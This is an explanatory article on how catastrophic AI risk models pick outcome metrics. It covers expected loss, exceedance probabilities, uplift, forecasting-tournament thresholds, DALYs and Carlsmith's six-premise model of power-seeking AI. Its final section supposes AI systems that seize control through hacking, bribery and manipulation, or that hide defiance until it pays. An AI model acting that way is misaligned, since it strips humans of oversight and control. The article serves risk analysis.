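# How quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk choose which harms to count

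## What an outcome metric is and where it sits in a risk model

Quantitative models of AI risk estimate how probable an AI-caused disaster is over some period and how large it would be. Models of catastrophic risk cover misuse, such as AI helping people attack computer networks or build biological weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people running them. Regulators have started to ask for such estimates. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced AI models to model and estimate these risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define the phrase and that specialists disagree about what it should mean.

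Any quantitative model of catastrophic AI risk ends in a quantity that represents harm, such as deaths, dollars lost in a year, or the chance of human extinction this century. The outcome metric is that quantity together with the rules for counting it. Two teams can agree on every probability in a model and still report very different risks if one counts deaths and the other counts money.

### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

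A definition of risk that AI researchers now borrow comes from the engineers who assessed nuclear reactors. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole list of triplets:

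R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The outcome metric is the x, which Kaplan and Garrick describe as the measure of damage. They mostly leave its choice to the analyst. They allow for several kinds of damage, in which case x is a set of numbers. Their example is a train carrying spent nuclear fuel for 1,000 miles. A table gives the probability that at least N people receive at least a dose D of radiation. The probability is about 12 in a million for one person and the smallest dose, and about 4 in a billion for 1,000 people and the largest dose. The train and the physics are the same for both entries, so the probability changes by a factor of more than 2,000 solely because the definition of the bad outcome changes.

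Kaplan and Garrick also held that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. This is a defensible ideal for the probability p, but evidence cannot settle the choice of damage measure x in the same way. An analyst cannot learn from data on reactor pipes whether to count evacuated towns as well as deaths. The requirement to agree therefore applies only after both people have chosen the same x. Critics of reactor studies also complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete, and Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category for "other" scenarios with its own probability. That category does not capture kinds of damage that x leaves out, which count as zero however likely they are.

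The same paper distinguishes a hazard, a source of danger, from a risk. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on a liner. Writers on AI usually treat an AI system's abilities as the hazard. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lays out the chain for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the hazard is a model with abilities in these fields, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For the hazard to lead to that consequence, someone must want to release an agent and must then obtain materials, carry out the work and get past any defences. For this reason, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat a score on a test of AI ability as an input to a risk model rather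 than its output.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn the chain into a product of three terms:

risk = how often someone sets the sequence going × the probability that it runs to its end × the harm if it does

AI can raise any of the three. The outcome metric supplies the unit of the last term, and so the unit of the answer.

### Five choices and an invented case

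To define an outcome metric, a modeller must choose five things: the kind of harm, the unit, the threshold above which harm counts as catastrophic (if there is one), the time window, and how much of the harm must be due to AI. To see the effect of each choice, suppose criminals who use AI launch 200 attacks a year on companies. Each attack has a 1% chance of success, each success costs the victim $5 million, and nobody dies.

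*Expected harm* is the average harm over a period. To calculate it, the modeller multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds the results. Here that gives 200 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $10 million a year. The kind of harm is economic and the unit is dollars. If the modeller counts deaths instead, the expected harm is zero, and it stays zero even if the attacks become ten times as frequent. Changing the unit within the same kind of harm is less drastic but still matters. "Two successful attacks a year" and "$10 million a year" describe the same facts, but only the dollar figure would rise if each successful attack began to cost $50 million.

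*Exceedance probability* is the probability that harm in a given period passes a stated threshold. Suppose there are 200 attempted attacks in a year, each with an independent 1% chance of success, and each success causes $5 million in losses. The chance of any loss at all is about 87%, because the chance that all 200 attacks fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance that the year's losses exceed $10 million, which takes at least three successes, is about 32%. The chance that they exceed $20 million is about 5%. The chance that they exceed $1 billion is zero, because losses would total $1 billion if all 200 attacks succeeded.

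The time window also changes the result. At the same rate of attack, the chance of at least one success is roughly 15% over a month and close to certainty over ten years, so a probability of catastrophe has no definite meaning without a stated period. The modeler must also choose whether to apply a loss threshold to each event or to the year's total. No single attack in this example costs more than $5 million, so losses would never exceed a threshold of $10 million per event, but the yearly total would exceed $10 million in about one year in three.

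*Uplift*, or marginal risk, is the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it. Suppose that without AI the same criminals would manage 150 attacks a year with a success rate of 0.8%. They would then have 1.2 expected successes and cause $6 million in expected losses, compared with $10 million with AI, so the uplift is $4 million a year. In terms of exceedance, AI raises the chance of at least one success from about 70% to about 87%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends that models of misuse separate baseline harm from the additional harm that AI enables. The uplift still depends on which baseline is chosen. If AI products already on the market had raised expected losses to $9 million, a company about to release a new one could use that figure as its baseline and truthfully report an uplift of $1 million.

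| Outcome metric | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Expected deaths in a year | 0 |
| Expected loss in a year | $10 million |
| Expected loss in a year that AI adds to a world without it | $4 million |
| Chance of at least one success in a month | about 15% |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | about 87% |
| Chance of losing more than $10 million in a year | about 32% |
| Chance of losing more than $20 million in a year | about 5% |
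| Chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year | 0 |

None of these rows is wrong. They answer different questions, and someone who sees only one of them cannot work out the others.

Expected harm is probably the most natural single figure to report, but it loses the most information. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, notes that an average does not show whether the risk comes from many small accidents or a few enormous ones. Suppose that all 200 attacks in the invented case depend on the same software flaw, and that there is a 1% chance that defenders have failed to fix it. Either every attack succeeds or none does. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the chance of any loss that year drops from 87% to 1%, and the loss, if it happens, is $1 billion. Kaplan and Garrick objected for this sort of reason to the slogan that risk is probability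 *times* consequence. They preferred "probability *and* consequence", and wanted analysts to report the whole curve of exceedance probabilities, from small damage to large.

Independence between attacks is a doubtful assumption about the world, not part of the metric. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal access, in which attackers learn from their first hundred failures before they try again. Wrongly assuming independence can badly distort the estimated chance of an extreme year without changing the estimated average, so the choice of metric also determines which modelling errors matter.

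### Where the metrics come from

People choose outcome metrics in several kinds of work, often without using the term. Scenario models follow a chain of events to its end and report harm in a unit that suits the domain. The cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, report dollar losses. Forecasting surveys ask for the probability of a specific event, such as human extinction, by a specific date. Expert severity ratings place different kinds of harm on a shared scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), specialists spread their probabilities over levels from negligible to catastrophic for ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy. Laws set thresholds in casualties and money, while company policies mostly set theirs at levels of AI ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety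 Thresholds* reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Economic models tend to convert a catastrophe into lost consumption or welfare, which can then be weighed against the gains from AI.

A risk model needs probabilities whatever its metric, and for events with no history these often come from people. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists when data are scarce. The nuclear industry has long relied on it. In the Delphi method, the best-known form, panel members answer anonymously, a facilitator circulates a summary of their answers and reasons, and the members revise their estimates over further rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop one forceful or famous member from swaying the group.

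Murray and colleagues use a modified Delphi procedure, the IDEA protocol. Their experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. The modellers fit a probability distribution to each set of answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from all the distributions and records the total harm. From the resulting spread of possible losses, they can make claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage".

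Expert estimates have well-known weaknesses. People overrate the probability of events that come easily to mind, such as much-discussed disasters. Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts in calibration (so that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time) and choosing panels with varied backgrounds, but neither remedy creates evidence. The workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper included specialists in both AI safety and risk modelling, yet Jackson and colleagues concede that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on.

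Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards, from asteroids to AI. They found no single best method but argued that the field should make more use of Delphi and related methods of eliciting expert judgement. They also noticed that the claims concerned different outcomes. Some authors estimated the probability of extinction, others that of a collapse of civilisation or a global catastrophe, and some did not specify a severity. Better elicitation would not fix this, because the facilitator has to choose the outcome before sending the first questionnaire, and the experts can then only improve their estimates for that outcome.

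### Why the choice weighs more for AI than for aviation

Civil aviation has outcome metrics too, and they attract little controversy. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flight. This is a design target, not an accident statistic, but everyone can recognise the outcome it refers to. When an aircraft does crash, investigators can count the dead and usually find the cause, so a poor metric or estimate would eventually show up in the accident record. The nuclear industry was corrected in this way in 1979, when a series of equipment failures and human errors at Three Mile Island led to an accident that, according to Touzet and colleagues, analysts had struggled to predict with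 traditional methods.

Murray and colleagues write that data on realised harm directly linked to AI are scarce, which makes risk models hard to validate. They name biological weapons as a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years at least gives an upper bound for the estimates. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and are hard to combine.

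Even when a harm is recorded, it is difficult to attribute to AI. Jackson and colleagues observe that the standard registers of software vulnerabilities typically do not note whether AI played a part in an incident, even when other sources confirm that it did, and that damage figures for cyber incidents vary widely between sources. They also expect uplift to become harder to measure, because as attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders cannot observe, baseline data on attacks without AI will become harder to find. Controlled trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure what AI adds.

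Estimates of a risk can differ widely when there is no record to constrain them. Beard and colleagues give an example from outside AI, in which two analyses estimated the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Murray and colleagues see quantification as part of the remedy, since a numerical prediction can be checked and found wrong, while "significantly" is too vague to check. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not move, somebody can go back and find the mistake. This is a good argument for numbers, but it applies only to outcomes that someone measures and that can recur. It applies tolerably well to money lost to cybercrime, despite the poor data, but not at all to extinction. A modeller who wants to be open to correction therefore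 has a reason to count dollars, even if financial loss is not what makes the risk catastrophic.

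## Deaths and human extinction as outcomes

Forecasters of catastrophic risk often count deaths because people who fear an AI catastrophe mostly fear that it will kill people. Dollar losses recur every year, which lets modellers check forecasts of them, but deaths have practical advantages too. Most governments record them, and a death counts the same whatever caused it, so forecasters can compare AI with nuclear war or natural pandemics. People with opposite views of AI can also agree on the answer to a question such as "will a human-caused epidemic kill more than 100,000 people in 2028?", so whoever runs the forecasting exercise can settle it.

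A forecaster who counts deaths must decide how many make a catastrophe, and the thresholds in use vary widely. One current survey uses 50 deaths, which a single airliner crash could exceed. Other exercises use 100,000 deaths, or one million in a single year. A member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that uses the one-million threshold, points out that the Rwandan genocide of 1994 would not have met it, since it killed about 800,000 people in 100 days. A much higher threshold, though still short of extinction, is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means over 800 million people. Neither world war killed more than 100 million.

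### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, according to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Institute. Some were specialists in AI or other threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions in politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and revised them as they argued.

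The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as either the end of the species or a fall in world population below 5,000. For each outcome, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause it by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The table gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
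|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Almost the same people answered both questions under the same conditions, so comparing these figures shows the effect of the threshold unusually clearly. For 2100, the experts' estimate for catastrophe is four times their estimate for extinction, and the superforecasters' is between five and six times theirs. For 2030, the ratios are about 17 for the experts and 100 for the superforecasters. Participants evidently thought that an AI able to kill nearly everyone was much less likely to exist within eight years than one able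 to cause a lesser disaster.

The threshold also changed which danger looked worse. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. A funder would therefore conclude that nuclear war deserved more attention if they read only the catastrophe forecasts, and that AI did if they read only the extinction forecasts.

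Not everyone considers extinction from AI much less likely than mass death. An older survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, which Hadshar lists for comparison, put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100 at 5%, and gave the same chance that it would end humanity. Those answers make sense if one expects an AI that can kill a billion people to be able to kill everyone, but most of the tournament's participants did not expect that.

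Much of the teams' disagreement about extinction was about whether at least 5,000 people would survive. Sceptical teams observed that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 belong to peoples with no outside contact, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or might kill people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Both sides made fair arguments about the question the organisers asked, but that question doesn't count an AI killing everyone except 10,000 people in remote places as extinction. The sceptics' forecast would be correct in that case, though few of them would find the outcome reassuring.

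The threshold can also widen or narrow a disagreement between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. For the death of more than 60% of humans within five years, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The two groups therefore differed by a factor of about 170 on existential catastrophe and 32 on mass death, which suggests that they disagreed partly about whether survivors would rebuild.

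The tournament also shows a limit to the practical case for counting deaths, because questions about 2100 can't be settled in time to reward the winners, and nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction. For dates after 2030 the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn credit for predicting what other forecasters will say. The superforecasters who did best at this gave a median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. Hadshar suggests that skill at reciprocal scoring may correlate with accuracy, but also that superforecasters are a small social group who know one another's opinions. Nobody will know for decades which explanation is right.

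### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a monthly survey about AI, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), and compares the views of experts with those of the general public. According to the Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the respondents in August and September 2025 were 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, which means many of them do not build or study AI systems themselves.

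The panel turned to catastrophic risk in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results, which also include forecasts of democratic backsliding and cybercrime losses. One question asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives a probability of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031, dates near enough that the panel may be able to learn from its errors.

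The harm-event figure covers economic damage as well as deaths. Respondents most often expected the event to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A cyberattack could easily do $100 billion in damage without killing 50 people (treating the two halves of the threshold as equivalent implies a value of $2 billion per death). Fewer respondents expected the event to come from transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, which are more likely to meet the threshold through deaths.

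The Institute defined mass death nearly as the tournament did, as a global catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that within five years kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. It also asked respondents to imagine two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave the catastrophe a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 under slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% under rapid progress. The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

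The same panel gave 62% to a serious AI disaster by 2050 and either 1% or 5% to a catastrophic one. A reader who saw only the 62% would get a very different idea of what experts think from one who saw only the 1% or 5%. The obvious explanation for the gap is the threshold, since 800 million deaths is 16 million times as many as 50. But the harm-event question didn't specify a scenario, so some of the gap could reflect different assumptions about AI progress.

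One can put a rough limit on how much. A consistent forecaster's overall probability is an average of the probabilities for each possible future, weighted by how likely each future is. If the slow and rapid scenarios are the two extremes, the overall probability of mass death by 2050 should lie between 1% and 5%. The gap between 62% and that figure is then at least twelvefold and at most 62-fold. Assumptions about progress can move the answer within this range but cannot close the gap. (Group medians need not obey this rule exactly, so it is only a guide.)

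The remaining gap of twelvefold or more comes from the death threshold, the alternative of $100 billion in damage, and the requirement that AI cause the mass deaths directly. The published medians do not separate the effects of these three differences. If half of the 62% came from expensive events that killed fewer than 50 people, the forecast for deaths alone would be 31%, and the gap would shrink to between sixfold and 31-fold. The death threshold would probably still explain most of that gap.

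Assumptions about AI progress also affected forecasts in the 2022 tournament. In a follow-up survey, the organisers told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. These three- to fourfold increases are close to the panel's fivefold one. Anyone who quotes a probability of AI catastrophe without stating what it assumes about progress could therefore be off by a factor of several, even before accounting for the choice of threshold.

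In the 2026 results, the estimated probability falls much more slowly than the death toll rises. Raising the required number of deaths 16-million-fold reduces the estimate at most 62-fold. Experts may believe that AI disasters have no natural upper limit, so that if AI kills 50 people, it could well go on to kill millions. In their written reasons, however, some respondents argued that smaller disasters would act as warnings and lead to protective rules before the toll reached 10% of the world's population. People asked about an unprecedented event may also simply pick a small round number, such as 1% or 5%.

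### Epidemics with and without AI

The best-studied threshold between 50 deaths and a tenth of humanity is 100,000 deaths from an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) had reached certain levels of skill.

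The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus. In the influenza scenario, the estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

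This design largely avoids having to attribute deaths to AI. The epidemic counts whether or not the culprits used a chatbot, and the effect of AI is the difference between the two forecasts, or 1.2 percentage points a year in the virology case. The difference also includes any help AI gives to defence, such as faster vaccines. But it does not isolate AI as the cause, because a world in which AI matches top virologists probably differs in other ways too, and respondents may have adjusted their forecasts for those differences.

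Most participants expected the first condition, AI reaching that level on the virology test, to be met after 2030, but the Institute and a partner organisation found that OpenAI's o3 model had already met it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast then implied a risk five times their baseline.

Even a threshold of 100,000 deaths is too high for researchers to correct a model quickly from the historical record. If the true risk of an epidemic that large is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is about 86%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore be weak evidence for either estimate over the other, although the deaths themselves would be easy enough to count.

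A laboratory trial offers a faster, indirect check. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Of those with only internet access, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had the language models of summer 2025. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had predicted 12% without the models and 27% with them. Before the result, forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and those who answered again afterwards put it at 0.2%. They seem right not to have treated the trial as decisive, since it tested models that are now old and measured only one of the obstacles to an attack.

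Forecasts also varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The definition was also slightly broader, since an outbreak now also qualified if it did $1 trillion in damage. In both studies "human-caused" includes accidents, and Parry and colleagues give a laboratory leak as an example, so some of the baseline risk is unrelated to terrorism or AI.

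A forecast of whether deaths exceed 100,000 also does not show by how much. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports expected deaths as well. His model covers only lone attackers and very small groups. It multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, then factors in the resulting deaths. Righetti's central estimate of those deaths is 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

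Righetti estimates that AI able to coach attackers in both laboratory work and planning would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped to find new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year. A forecast with a fixed threshold would miss any part of this further increase that came from deadlier, rather than more frequent, epidemics. But expected deaths depend heavily on the worst cases, which are the least understood. His 90% range for the 14,000 estimate runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

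### Which deaths belong to AI

The epidemic studies compare a world that has some AI ability with a world that lacks it. Most death forecasts instead count disasters caused by AI, which requires a rule for deciding when AI is the cause. Samotsvety's forecasts show how much can depend on that rule. Seven members of the group estimated the chance that each of a list of calamities would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. Their estimates were 23% for war, 22% for natural pandemics and 10% for AI. An event could count under several headings, so a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. Adding up the percentages would therefore count some disasters more than once.

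Individual estimates for AI ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster calculated 40% from a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it does not (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4). The 70% figure included deaths from wars fought with AI. If such wars made up half of the danger in both cases, excluding them would have lowered the estimate to 20%. Another comment shows uncertainty about whether to count AI-caused wars under AI. Some of the spread in estimates may therefore reflect different readings of the question.

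Suppose a war in which both armies use AI to choose targets kills two million people, and historians later conclude that it would have killed 1.5 million without AI. If every death in a war fought with AI counts, the toll is two million, which exceeds the one-million threshold. If only the additional deaths count, the toll is 500,000, which does not. Now suppose instead that a mistaken AI warning started the war, but soldiers fought it entirely with ordinary weapons. AI killed nobody directly, yet without it all two million people would have lived. A rule about direct causes therefore gives a higher toll than a rule about additional deaths in the first case and a lower one in the second.

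The definitions in use also differ on whether indirect harm counts. The LEAP question on mass death requires AI to cause the catastrophe directly. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The mistaken warning would count under the OECD's definition but might well not count under LEAP's.

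The panel's experts faced this problem when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about mass death from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The Institute also calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Respondents with high ratios argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those with low ratios considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. But AI could be present in every future war without making any of them more likely or more deadly, so its involvement alone doesn't show that it adds to the risk. The additional-deaths rule handles this better, but it requires an estimate of what would have happened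 without AI, which death records can't provide.

### Slow deaths, injuries and illness

A short time window makes attribution easier, since a sudden rise in deaths stands out against the ordinary death rate and usually has an identifiable cause. But it excludes slow disasters. One of Samotsvety's forecasters cites an estimate that the collapse of the Soviet Union led to three million excess deaths over ten years in Russia alone. That averages 300,000 a year, so a threshold of one million deaths in a single year would probably exclude it.

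The five-year window can also exclude a slower catastrophe, even one with more deaths than the threshold requires. If AI undermined economies and governments so badly that 60 million additional people died every year for 20 years, roughly doubling the world's current annual death toll, the additional deaths would total 1.2 billion. That is 1.5 times the 800 million needed for a catastrophe, but each five-year period would contain only 300 million of them, under 4% of humanity, and the question would resolve as "no catastrophe". A longer window, or a running total with no window, would count these deaths as a catastrophe, although forecasters would find it harder to agree on how much of the decline was due to AI.

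Counting only deaths also leaves out everyone who survives with an injury or a lasting illness. The OECD includes injury in its definition of harm, and some laws count serious injuries as well as deaths. None of the death forecasts described above counts injuries. This omission makes no difference to an extinction forecast, but it matters a good deal for an epidemic that kills relatively few people and makes millions ill for years.

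Health economists have a unit for this purpose, the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life, either through early death or through time spent in poor health:

DALYs = (deaths × years of life lost per death) + (non-fatal cases × disability weight × years of illness)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose one epidemic kills 110,000 elderly people who would otherwise have lived another eight years on average, and everyone else recovers completely. The loss is 880,000 DALYs. A second epidemic kills 60,000 younger people who would have lived another 50 years, and leaves a million survivors with an illness of weight 0.2 for ten years. The loss is 5 million DALYs, with 3 million from deaths and 2 million from illness. Only the first epidemic passes a threshold of 100,000 deaths, although the second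 causes nearly six times the loss in DALYs.

Measuring harm in DALYs requires deciding how bad each condition is relative to death, which is partly a moral judgement. An old person's death also counts for less than a young person's, which many people find objectionable. And the total depends on how long survivors stay ill, so the organisers of a forecasting contest might have to wait a decade to settle a question. This delay makes DALYs a poor choice for a contest, but they are still a plausible choice for a model of expected harm.

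The tournament, the 2026 panel, Samotsvety, the epidemic studies and Righetti all report deaths or the probability that deaths will exceed a given number. None reports disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), though other models may well do so. Biological risk would be the natural place to start using them, because Righetti's model already estimates deaths per epidemic. Converting its output to DALYs would also require the ages of the victims, the number of survivors with lasting illness, and the severity and duration of that illness.

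## Loss of human control and of political freedom as outcomes

Measures of death and illness would show no harm if everyone lived a long and healthy life but had no say in humanity's future. Some modellers think such a future could be about as bad as extinction. They therefore use disempowerment, meaning humanity's loss of the ability to steer its own future, as the final outcome in their models, whether or not anyone dies. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares disempowerment with the position of chimpanzees today. Chimpanzees have very little power relative to humans, even though no single person or institution rules the world, and a count of dead chimpanzees would not capture this.

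Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. The research review *extinction of the human species* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the premature end of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of that life's potential. This includes a collapse without recovery and some dystopias. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly groups extinction, collapse and permanent disempowerment together as endpoints. By contrast, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes only scenarios in which all or almost all humans die.

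Suppose two modellers agree that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, a 1% chance of causing a permanent collapse and a 4% chance of taking permanent control of a surviving population. The one who counts only extinction reports a 2% risk, and the one who counts every existential catastrophe reports 7%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems which seek power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

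His argument has six premises. He gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
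| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended, high-impact ways, for example causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

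The last three rows measure the outcome in money, power and the value of the future, respectively. The estimated chance of disaster is 14% if the model stops at monetary damage and 5.4% if it continues to disempowerment.

The difference between those two figures depends on whether people can contain AI systems that have already done enormous damage. Carlsmith considers that quite possible, because after a serious accident companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or even agree to ban some systems worldwide. He notes that countries such as the United States used less nuclear power after nuclear accidents, and that societies have avoided human cloning. But he also thinks that cautious developers could lose business to reckless ones, and that some AI systems might behave well for years because open defiance was not yet worth the risk. If AI also improved very quickly, people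 would have little time to learn from the first failures. He gives climate change as a less hopeful comparison, because scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and the problem is still getting worse.

None of Carlsmith's premises requires anyone to die. He discusses weapons and extinction as possible routes to disempowerment, but he also lists hacking, bribery, political manipulation and the sale of useful goods and services. The premises also don't require a single AI to take over, since many systems could compete with one another while humans lost influence over all of them.

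The fifth premise requires nearly all of humanity to lose power permanently, so a lasting dictatorship whose leaders kept firm control of their AI would not count. A world in which people share power with AI systems they can't remove would also fall short of full disempowerment, though Carlsmith calls that situation dire and doubts it would be stable.

The last premise is largely a moral judgement. At 95% it barely changes the result, but a reader who gave AI rule an even chance of turning out well would put the final figure at 2.7%. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment imposed by systems that people have lost control of, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) also treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims, so a reader can accept the first without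 the second.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Many changes to the premises could produce such an increase, with different consequences for anyone checking the model. Doubling the probability of the third premise, from 40% to 80%, would raise the overall estimate to about 10% and the chance of trillion-dollar damage to 27%. Doubling the fifth would raise the overall estimate equally but leave the chance of such damage at 14%. An observer therefore cannot infer from the probability of catastrophe alone how many warnings to expect.

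### The interactive version

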